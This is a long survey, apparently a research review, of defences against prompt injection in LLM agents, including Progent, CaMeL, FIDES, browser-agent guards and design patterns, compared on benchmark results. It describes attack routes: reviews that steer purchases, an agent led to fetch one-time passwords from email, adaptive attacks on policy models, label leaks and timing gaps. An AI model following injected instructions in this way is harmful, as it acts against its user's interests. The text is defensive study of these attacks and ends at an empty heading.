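| The agent's message to the user | 23 |
| Content sent to a recipient the guard had rightly allowed | 21 |
| A sensitive value that the user had left to untrusted content | 7 |

All 23 cases in the first row come from a single injection task that promotes a hotel, so the proportions reflect the benchmark more than real attackers. But the guard could not have stopped any of them, because they involved no tool call.

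A reply to the user is also model output, so a guard could inspect it before the user sees it. But the guard would need a rule for deciding which recommendations are honest. Harm done by text is therefore as much a problem for the fourth premise as for the second.

### The point outside the model

A model only produces tokens, and other software turns them into actions, so a developer can always add a check between the two. Shi and colleagues check each tool call, because it has a name and typed arguments that code can compare with a rule. How clearly these describe the action depends on the tool. A call to `place_order` with a product and a price is easy to interpret, but a click on element 38 is not, and a tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything in one call.

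In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues for enforcing security in the code that executes a browser agent's actions. He founded FillApp and draws on a year of running such an agent. In his design, the agent clicks on an element by its reference number, and ordinary code looks up the element's label before clicking. If the label contains a word such as "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password", the code blocks the click unless the user has explicitly confirmed it. If the agent clicked by screen coordinates instead, the code would have much less to check.

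This rule is weak for the earphone task because "Place order" contains none of those words and the website chooses its own labels. The design uses a vision model to find and label buttons that appear only in an image, so a keyword check would run on the model's description. Vardanyan reports that his agent completed 45 of 53 challenges on WebGames, a benchmark of browser skills, but he reports no test of these safety rules against attacks.

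His other proposals are stronger. One limits each agent to the few sites its job needs. He cites a demonstration by the browser company Brave against Perplexity's Comet, in which a request to summarise a page led the agent to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. An agent without access to the email site could not have done this. Another withholds clicking and typing tools from an agent that reads and summarises, so no review can make it order earphones. A third removes private messages from the page before the model reads it, so a hijacked model cannot leak them, provided the code finds every part of the page that contains them.

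Vardanyan concludes that developers should build specialised agents and give up on general browsing. This restriction makes the fourth premise true because it limits agents to jobs for which someone can write the policy in advance.

### Why a fixed policy is too coarse

A fixed policy is enough for the earphone comparison, since it only has to exclude placing orders. Open tasks are harder. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers, gives two examples. Both use a payment rule from CaMeL, a defence that plans each task before reading anything untrusted. Roughly, the rule requires the recipient's details to come from the user.

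The same rule can be too strict for one request and too lenient for another. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the legitimate payment if the account details are in the bill. If she asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a certain shop, the agent may look up the price online. A malicious page can then inflate the payment, because the rule does not restrict the amount.

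Sometimes nobody can know at the start of a task which permissions an agent will need. An agent investigating a crash may learn only from an error log which files it has to read and change. Xiang and colleagues therefore argue that policies have to change during a task, and that a model has to judge at least some of the changes. They would give that model a structured description of the change, not raw web text. They accept that using a model rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim instead to make attacks difficult.

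An experiment with ROPE shows roughly how large the drawbacks of a fixed policy are. ROPE's guard follows rules that restrict where the value of each sensitive argument may come from. A model drafted the default rules before any task began, and the researchers reviewed them. For each task, another model reads the user's request and adjusts the defaults, without seeing any web content. The table below gives results for a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDyn's tasks.

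| Policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Fixed defaults | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Defaults adjusted by Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Defaults adjusted by one of three cheaper models | 20.0%–23.3% | 1.6%–5.8% |

Ma and colleagues wrote a policy that trusts no model at run time. The agent completed about half as many tasks under this policy as it did without a defence. Letting a strong model adjust the default rules recovered much of the loss, but when cheaper models adjusted them, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded than with the defaults unchanged. When the software ignored every adjustment that loosened a rule, no attacks succeeded with any of the models, but with the cheaper ones the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks.

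### How Progent writes and changes its rules

Progent allows the policy to change and tries to control the changes with code. Its policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool. If the user asks for the best earphones under £80, one rule might be:

allow `place_order` when price < 80 and quantity == 1

For each call, the guard checks the rules that forbid that tool, then those that allow it, and blocks the call if none applies. By default, the agent then receives an error message and can try something else.

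Each condition checks only the arguments of the current call, so the rule above would allow a second order for one pair just as it allowed the first, unless the policy had changed in between. The rule also allows any product in the price range, including the one that a dishonest review promotes.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees anything untrusted. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

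Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that someone has emailed her. At first the agent can only search for that email. To complete the list, it must post a summary of recent emails to her Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up her Slack name, the model restricts messages to that recipient.

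The new policy may reflect an injection, because the model has read untrusted text. Progent therefore compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows and P′ is the new policy, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If this holds, the change only removes permissions, and the software applies it. Any other change needs approval, even one that swaps one permitted recipient for another. Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls cannot grow between approvals.

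The property follows directly from the check, and it limits what a hijacked policy model can do. But it doesn't establish that the first policy was right or that the approver makes good decisions. The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or rejects everything. If the approver accepts everything, the theorem offers no protection, because the approver also accepts an attacker's expansion.

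Shi and colleagues used that setting in their main experiments to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another injection benchmark, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. These are good results, but they measure how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the policies rather than the protection provided by the solver's check.

Another of their results is better evidence for the fourth premise. With the first policy and no updates, attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5%, and the agent remained as useful as before. An attacker cannot influence that policy, although a model still generates it. The result may not hold for open tasks, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, according to Li and colleagues.

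Progent also lets an organisation add fixed rules that take priority over the model's. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policy then allows only calls that the fixed rules allow. This doesn't follow from their definitions, because when no fixed rule applies to a call, the software consults the model's policy, which may allow it. The fixed rules do guarantee that any call they explicitly forbid stays forbidden. An organisation that wants to limit the model therefore has to write rules that forbid calls, since a list of allowed calls will not restrict it.

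### The independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a test of Progent on a weaker model than its designers had used. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to run the agent and to write and update the policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo (banking, Slack and workspace, which covers email and calendars) and paired each task with every injection goal in the same part. They left out the travel tasks, on which the small model got stuck in very long loops. They ran the test three times and averaged the results.

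The evaluation used AgentDojo's standard attack and one new adaptive attack, designed to make the policy model permit the attacker's action. Progent ran with its default settings, which let the policy expand.

| Part of AgentDojo | Attack success, no defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
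| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut mean attack success to about a sixth, but the agent completed two fifths fewer user tasks while under attack. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

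The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the banking tasks, Progent prevented most attacks without reducing utility. In the workspace tasks, it halved utility and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. The small model had not followed the injections there, since most of those tasks required only reading and summarising.

The adaptive attack succeeded less often overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think that aiming the text at the policy model probably made it less persuasive to the agent, and they acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack. In banking, however, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 1.9% to 3.7%. They dismiss this rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation they report for either figure (0.7 and 1.3 points). Still, there were only 72 banking cases (nine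 injection goals for each of eight tasks), so the rise amounts to between one and two extra successes per run.

All three runs used the same 24 user tasks, so the sample is small despite the repetition. The test also covered only one defence, one small model and one hand-written adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, which they consider the obvious next experiment. Such an attack is also the most serious threat to the fourth premise.

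Employees of LaunchSafe wrote the paper. The company builds security tools for agents on the same principle as Progent, deterministic enforcement outside the model. It therefore has a commercial interest in a good result for Progent, although the paper openly describes Progent's drawbacks and says that its robustness against a serious adaptive attacker remains unproven.

Ma and colleagues have since tested Progent with a stronger adaptive attack, in which a program rewrites each injection over six rounds in response to the defence. On AgentDyn, it succeeded more than 12% of the time against Progent with two of the models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. In a different test, which spread the attacker's goal over several steps, attack success with Progent was 8.7% and 15.1% on the same two models, against 71.0% and 69.8% with no defence. Unless Progent's code has a bug, each successful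 action was one that the policy allowed at that moment. (Ma and colleagues were comparing Progent with their own defence, so they too had a reason to prefer one result.)

### What happens on longer tasks

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they suspected that existing benchmarks make defences look more usable than they are. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 for those in AgentDojo. Each task requires the agent to change its plan as it learns more, and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Combining the tasks with the injection goals gives 560 attack cases.

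| Agent's model | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | With Progent | Attack success, no defence | With Progent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

Progent stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented most of the agent's work. Li and colleagues found that its policy model often failed to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. The mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. Monotonic confinement does not prevent this, because a policy that becomes steadily more restrictive still satisfies it.

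CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models, so its attack success rate of zero is uninformative. DRIFT, which also plans in advance but lets a model revise the plan, did better than Progent. It completed 30.0% to 36.7% of tasks with the three stronger models, with attack success of about 3% or less. (Several of AgentDyn's designers also worked on DRIFT.)

These results give good reason to worry about lost utility, but they are weaker evidence about security. The attack was a single fixed template, and Li and colleagues say their attacks are weak against the latest models. They featured older models partly because newer ones have probably been trained on that template. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. A real deployment could let the user approve some steps, which might recover some of the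 lost tasks.

### Who holds the view, and what the makers deploy

Advocates of enforcement at the point of action disagree about the fourth premise. Vardanyan holds the strictest version, in which code makes every security decision and developers give up tasks that code cannot handle. Narisetty and colleagues call deterministic enforcement the most promising foundation, and regard tasks in which untrusted content must drive an action as the deepest open problem. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, lets a model write the policy and uses code to control how the policy grows. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for giving that model unrestricted text from the environment, but they also think some model has to take part in the decision.

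The companies that make agents combine code and models. Google and Anthropic have described their designs in enough detail to separate the two.

| Agent | Ordinary code | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's agent in Chrome | Enforces the list of sites where the agent may act, checks addresses that the model writes, and asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites | A classifier checks pages, a critic approves or vetoes actions, and a variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant |
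| Anthropic's Claude Code in auto mode | Hides tool results from the judge, blocks the action if the judge fails to answer, and stops the agent after repeated blocks | A probe scans incoming content, and a two-stage judge allows or blocks actions |

Chrome's critic and Claude Code's judge are both models that work at the point where actions are executed, so these designs rely on the third premise without the fourth. If either model approves an unwanted order, the code around it will let the order through unless another rule forbids it or the user refuses. Google's list of sites is closer to what the argument recommends, although a model can add sites to it.

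OpenAI's public position supports the first premise. Narisetty and colleagues quote the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This is a reason to put some protection outside the model, but it does not settle whether code or another model should provide that protection.

Two defences associated with Meta rely entirely on models. Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier that looks for injections in what the agent reads. On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, it reduced attack success only from 37.8% to 27.2%. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 20.8%, because the software discards a tool's whole output when the classifier flags it. Meta SecAlign is a version of the company's Llama 3.3 model trained to follow the user and ignore instructions in data. It completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks when there was no attack, and 9.0% of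 attacks succeeded.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that training the model may be the more practical defence. Their figures support this conclusion on utility. But when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to Meta SecAlign in a different test, the attacks succeeded 96% of the time, a weakness that AgentDyn's fixed attack could not have revealed.

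## Separating planning from untrusted content and tracking information flow

A model trained to ignore injected instructions still reads them. Designers can instead keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. The agent then needs another way to use that text, and software has to track where each piece of data came from.

### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads anything untrusted. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes it could turn hostile at any moment. Ordinary code, called the controller, runs the tools and passes messages between the two models.

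The controller stores untrusted text in variables and passes only the variables' names to the privileged model. In the earphone comparison, the privileged model requests the product pages, and the controller stores them in `$VAR1` and returns that name. The privileged model then requests a comparison of the pairs in `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the comparison, the controller stores it as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. The malicious review can distort the comparison, but the privileged model, which is the only one that can place an order, never receives the review's text.

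Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and show it to the privileged model. Free text has to stay in a variable because it could carry the injection to the privileged model.

He also called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes its protection. It also can't protect users who paste in untrusted text themselves.

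*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further weakness, which is that the pattern protects the choice of actions but not their arguments. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then carries out its plan exactly, and the document goes to the attacker.

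### How CaMeL runs a task

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to protect the arguments too. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model, or planner, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the user asks for the best earphones under £80, the program might be:

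```
pages = search_shop("wireless earphones under £80")
best = query_quarantined_llm("Which pair is the best value?",
                             pages, output_schema=ProductID)
place_order(product=best, quantity=1)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program one step at a time and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities. The value `pages` contains customers' reviews, so it is labelled untrusted. The quarantined model reads the pages and must return a product number. Because `best` was derived from `pages`, it inherits the untrusted label.

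Before the interpreter calls `place_order`, it checks the labels of the arguments against a policy for that tool. The quantity is trusted because the planner wrote it, so a review cannot change it from one pair to ten. The product is untrusted. If the policy requires a trusted product, the interpreter blocks the order or asks the user to approve it. If the policy allows any product, a dishonest review can determine which pair she gets, because labels don't correct a bad answer from the quarantined model.

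As with PlanGuard's list, a review cannot cause an order if the user asked only for a comparison, because the program then contains no call to `place_order`.

The planner has to write code that handles tool outputs it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an October 2026 paper that extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that this works only if the planner has a full description of what every tool returns, and that the original tests needed such descriptions too. Writing these descriptions is a modest, one-time job for a fixed set of tools. Predicting what an agent will find on a computer screen is much harder, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for computer-use agents become long and expensive because they have to cover every possibility.

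### What "provable security" covers

Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks "with provable security", compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The 77% is a measurement, separate from the security claim that CaMeL blocks any tool call whose policy forbids the labels on its arguments, whatever the untrusted text contains.

This claim assumes that the user's request contains no untrusted text, that the policies are correct, that each tool labels its output correctly and that the interpreter propagates those labels correctly. It does not assume that any model can recognise an attack or that the quarantined model is trustworthy.

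The support for the claim is a design argument. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, which would prove that the interpreter's labels capture every flow they should. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. They also say that prompt injection is not yet solved, partly because users have to specify and maintain the policies.

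### How CaMeL performs in other tests

Other researchers have measured much lower utility. The 67% that some of them quote for the original test comes from the first version of the CaMeL paper. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted CaMeL's released code and ran it on all of AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and with MiMo-v2.5, and turned the policies off in some runs to see how much they contributed. The attack counts below cover only the runs that finished.

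| Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

These tests don't refute the 77% figure, because they used different models and adaptations from the original, and four of the table's five rows cover only the banking part of AgentDojo. But together with AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed no tasks, they suggest that the small loss of utility reported in the original paper does not carry over to other settings.

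In the banking runs, separating the models stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks, even with the policies off. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that no program for the user's task would contain. Turning on the policies stopped the other five attacks but cut utility by almost half. That looks like a poor trade, but AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to exploit the arguments that a plan leaves open, and the policies would matter more against attacks that were.

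Two of the five successes came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had read nothing untrusted, but it wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so the file's contents determined which actions the agent took.

CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that CaMeL was the most expensive. On the median task, it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

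### How labels combine

The labels in these systems follow a rule that dates from the 1970s. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a set of people who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels. The result is trusted only if both inputs are, and only people who may read both inputs may read it.

Suppose the user's delivery address is trusted and only she and the shop may read it, while anyone may read the malicious review. A text that draws on both gets the label

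(T, {user, shop}) ⊔ (U, everyone) = (U, {user, shop})

The agent may send this text to the shop but not to the reviewer, and must not use it where the policy requires trusted data.

A language model makes labelling harder because nobody can tell which parts of its input affected the output. The safe choice is to give the output the join of the labels on everything the model has read. For an ordinary agent, reading a single untrusted review then makes every later action untrusted.

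### How FIDES decides what to hide

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that hides data from the planner only when necessary. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each part's label with the label of the conversation so far. If a part would make the conversation less trusted, the software puts it in a variable. On the shopping page, the planner could see the shop's own product names and prices, but only variable names in place of the reviews.

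The planner can pass a variable to a tool, or ask a quarantined model a question about it and get the answer in another variable. It can also inspect the variable, which puts the text into the conversation and makes every later action untrusted. This option makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent can inspect the results and replan, although doing so restricts what it may do next.

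Before each tool call, the software checks one or both of two policies:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to call the tool, and every argument that matters, is trusted.
- Data may go only to recipients who are all allowed to read it.

The policy can treat arguments differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing an untrusted body. In the earphone task, an agent that has inspected the review can still recommend a pair but can no longer place an order.

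Costa and colleagues also describe relaxing the restrictions for short answers. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, each answer passes at most one bit of information from the untrusted text to the planner, and a policy may allow this. The agent could then ask whether an email contains a meeting request and, if it does, add the meeting to the calendar.

A one-bit answer is too short to contain an injected instruction, but it may still do harm. Choosing one of eight pairs of earphones takes three bits, and an attacker who controls those bits decides which pair is bought. The number of bits limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose between, not how bad they are. Costa and colleagues did not use this relaxation in their tests.

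### What FIDES guarantees

The guarantee against unwanted actions follows directly from the check. If the labels are correct and the policy requires trusted inputs for consequential tool calls, the check blocks all such calls once untrusted text has reached the planner.

For leaks, Costa and colleagues define a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of all stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect on that data of the tool calls in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that

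g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on all public data

This property is weaker than noninterference because it applies the same calls to both versions of the data and ignores that a different secret could have led the agent to make different calls. For example, if the agent visits a public page only when the user's balance is high, anyone who sees the visit learns something about her balance, but the property still holds. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property deliberately. They argue that noninterference would be too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret. They also assume a deterministic model, although real models sample their output.

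The definition has another limit, which the paper does not discuss. It counts the conversation as part of the program rather than the data. Suppose one tool reads a secret into the conversation and another then publishes it. The definition treats the published text as a fixed part of g, so g publishes the same text whether it starts from d₁ or d₂, and the property holds even though the secret is now public. FIDES would block the second call because the secret keeps its label in the conversation, so the software protects more than the formal property requires. Garby and colleagues make the related criticism that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a conversation with a language model.

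Garby and colleagues describe the result as a theorem about one agent loop with any set of tools. Costa and colleagues define the property in full and say the loop can enforce it, but they do not write out a proof.

### How FIDES performs

The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, both using GPT-4o and both with labels. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last gives the number of successful attacks, excluding cases that Costa and colleagues considered harmless or wrongly scored.

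| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks on both agents. Hiding untrusted text recovered some of the utility lost to the checks, about 8 percentage points on average. The gain was 16 points with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, because it was better at working with variables. A stronger model therefore makes this kind of defence more useful without weakening the guarantee.

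The zeros depend heavily on the labels. AgentDojo has none, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Nobody deploying an agent has a list of attacks to label from. In one banking task, for example, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description, which was labelled untrusted, but the amount was labelled trusted. The agent found the amount suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. Yet whoever makes a payment chooses both the amount and the description, so an outsider could have caused the change.

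### Leaks that labels can miss

Labels record what a program does, but a program can also reveal a secret by not doing something. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the user's balance, which is secret, is above £1,000. If the balance is high, the interpreter marks the variable as secret because the change depended on a secret condition. If the balance is low, the program skips the change and the variable stays public, so its value, "no", reveals that the balance is low.

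Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL's interpreter. It is a classic problem for systems that assign labels while a program runs, because they cannot label a step that never happens. The standard remedy is to stop the program whenever it tries to change a public variable in a branch that depends on secret data. This closes the gap, but an observer can still learn one bit from whether the program stopped.

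Leaking one bit per task may be tolerable, but retries can multiply the leak. When a CaMeL program fails, ordinary code outside the interpreter calls the planner again to write another. That code has no labels, so the new attempt starts with no record that it depends on why the last one failed. If each attempt can reveal one bit, twenty attempts can reveal twenty bits, enough to identify one value among about a million. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the planner, which reduces the leak but provides no formal guarantee.

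How much these gaps help an attacker depends on who writes the program. CaMeL's planner normally reads only the user's request, so a malicious review cannot make it write a program that leaks. The planner would write one only by chance, or if untrusted text reached it through an error message. The gaps therefore weaken the claim that CaMeL is provably safe more than they weaken the case for using it. Garby and colleagues built a language for agents, LLMbda, that also tracks labels through retries, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it.

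They also found a simpler error, which weakens the defence against injection itself. When a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. This was presumably a coding mistake and easy to correct, but a proof about the interpreter would have exposed it.

Even perfect labels would leave side channels, which are signals that reveal data without sending it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL has them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three kinds:

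- The number of times a program repeats a visible step can depend on a secret. If the agent opens one public page for each past order, the page's owner can count the orders.
- An error may occur only for some values of a secret.
- The time that a task takes may depend on a secret.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest limiting or batching repeated steps, handling errors and successes in the same way, and making sensitive operations take constant time. They do not test these measures in CaMeL. The measures would make the agent slower or more restricted, and a language model's response time is particularly hard to keep constant.

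### Whether lost utility is the right measure

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also designed FIDES, argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to this kind of defence. An agent with labels has to complete each task without breaking a policy. The undefended agent has no such restriction, although in practice many products ask the user before each consequential action. They propose counting the approvals. For n tasks, they define

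TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k approvals) / n

Earlier papers compared the defended agent's task completion rate with no approvals (TCR@0) to the undefended agent's rate with unlimited approvals (TCR@∞). Labels let the system request approval only when an action would break a policy. This alone cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

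The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES and shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means declaring it trusted. Suppose a user receives an email with a ten-item to-do list. If she endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten items without asking about each action. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any user approvals. It needed no approvals on WASP, but every task there has a plan that does not depend on what the agent reads.

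This is a good reply where the alternative is a person approving each action, but it is less convincing for a product like Claude Code, which now uses a judge model by default. Kolluri and colleagues also counted approvals only when there was no attack, and assumed that the user would grant them. Endorsement concentrates the risk in one decision. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list, the user has to notice it before she endorses the email, whereas separate approval requests would at least have shown her each action.

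### Giving up generality

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They ask instead which limited agents would be both useful and secure. Their principle is that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build such an agent, including the designs behind Willison's pattern and CaMeL.

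| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what goes into the calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which other software combines | Falsify the answer for that document |
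| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only as variables | Change the contents of the variables |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action that the request selects |

The last pattern addresses attacks in the user's own message, which the others trust.

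Making these agents more secure makes them less general. An action selector could open the shop's page of wireless earphones without any review affecting it, but it could not compare the earphones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce for a product recommender. In the earphone task, one quarantined model would read each review and return a score from one to five, and ordinary code would average the scores. The malicious review could still produce a five for the pair it promotes, but any dishonest customer can do that anyway. However, the agent could no longer report that several reviewers complained about the microphone, unless a developer had included a field for it.

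Designers have to judge how strict the format must be. A score from one to five leaves no room for a harmful suggestion. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a looser format, in which a quarantined model converts untrusted documentation into a formal description with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wonders whether that is safe, because a creative attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name of that length.

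## What has to be true of the web page

CaMeL and FIDES need tools that label the data they return. An email tool can find the sender in the message's header, but a browser returns a whole page, and all it knows about each part is which site sent it. A proof about a browser agent therefore has to include assumptions about the page. For the earphone task, it needs at least these:

- The text that the software labels is the text that the model reads, and the element that the guard checks is the element that the browser acts on.
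- Nothing relevant changes between the check and the action.
- Every element that a stranger could have written has an untrusted label, and every private element has a correct list of readers.
- The guard knows what a click could do, or assumes the worst.
- The shop's operator is honest, and nobody else can run code in its pages.

### One page in several versions

A browser receives a page as source code, builds the DOM from it and draws the result on the screen. It also builds an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page for screen readers. Many agents read snapshots made from that tree, and others work from screenshots. A check on one of these versions of the page protects an agent only if the version the agent reads has the same content.

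Vardanyan gives examples of how far the versions can differ. One text field on a form took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of the accessibility tree. The tree can omit a control that the developers never labelled. It can also list a button that a dialog box is covering, so the agent tries to click something the user could not reach. Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their content on a canvas, which is a single element in the DOM, so the cells visible in a screenshot of a spreadsheet have no separate DOM elements to label.

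Simplifying the page can also mix up labels. Playwright, the browser automation tool that SPIDES uses, often merges several DOM elements into one line of the snapshot. Software that gave the whole line one element's label could mark a customer's words as the shop's. Zverev and colleagues changed Playwright so that every byte of the snapshot has a label, and text that comes from several elements gets the join of their labels. The condition is

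ℓ(b) ⊒ ⊔ ℓ(e), over every element e that contributed to byte b

where ℓ gives the label and ⊒ means "at least as restrictive as". Ordinary code can meet this condition, but the trusted base then includes all the code that turns the DOM into a snapshot.

### Changes between the check and the action

A page can change while the agent is deciding what to do, and this can defeat a correct rule, such as ceLLMate's spending limit. ceLLMate's guard reads the total from the checkout page and stores it, because the browser discards that page before sending the order. If the agent doubles the quantity and checks out before the page updates the total, the guard approves the order using the old total.

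Meng and colleagues propose that the agent start each action only after all the effects of the previous one have finished. This generally requires the website's cooperation. Amazon, for example, disables its checkout button while it recalculates the total. As an interim measure, they put a program between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes.

Attackers can also exploit such gaps. Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate blocks all attacks of this kind because it never relies on the page's interface to interpret an action. That is true of rules that check only the web request, but the spending limit depends on a number in the page. A reviewer cannot change that number if the shop is honest and well built, so the protection depends partly on the shop.

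SPIDES is less sensitive to timing because its rules don't depend on a button's label. Once untrusted text has reached the model, every click on one of the user's trusted sites needs approval, whatever the button does at that moment. Before then, only the operator's scripts can have changed the button, and the design assumes the operator is trustworthy.

### Visible text can be an attack

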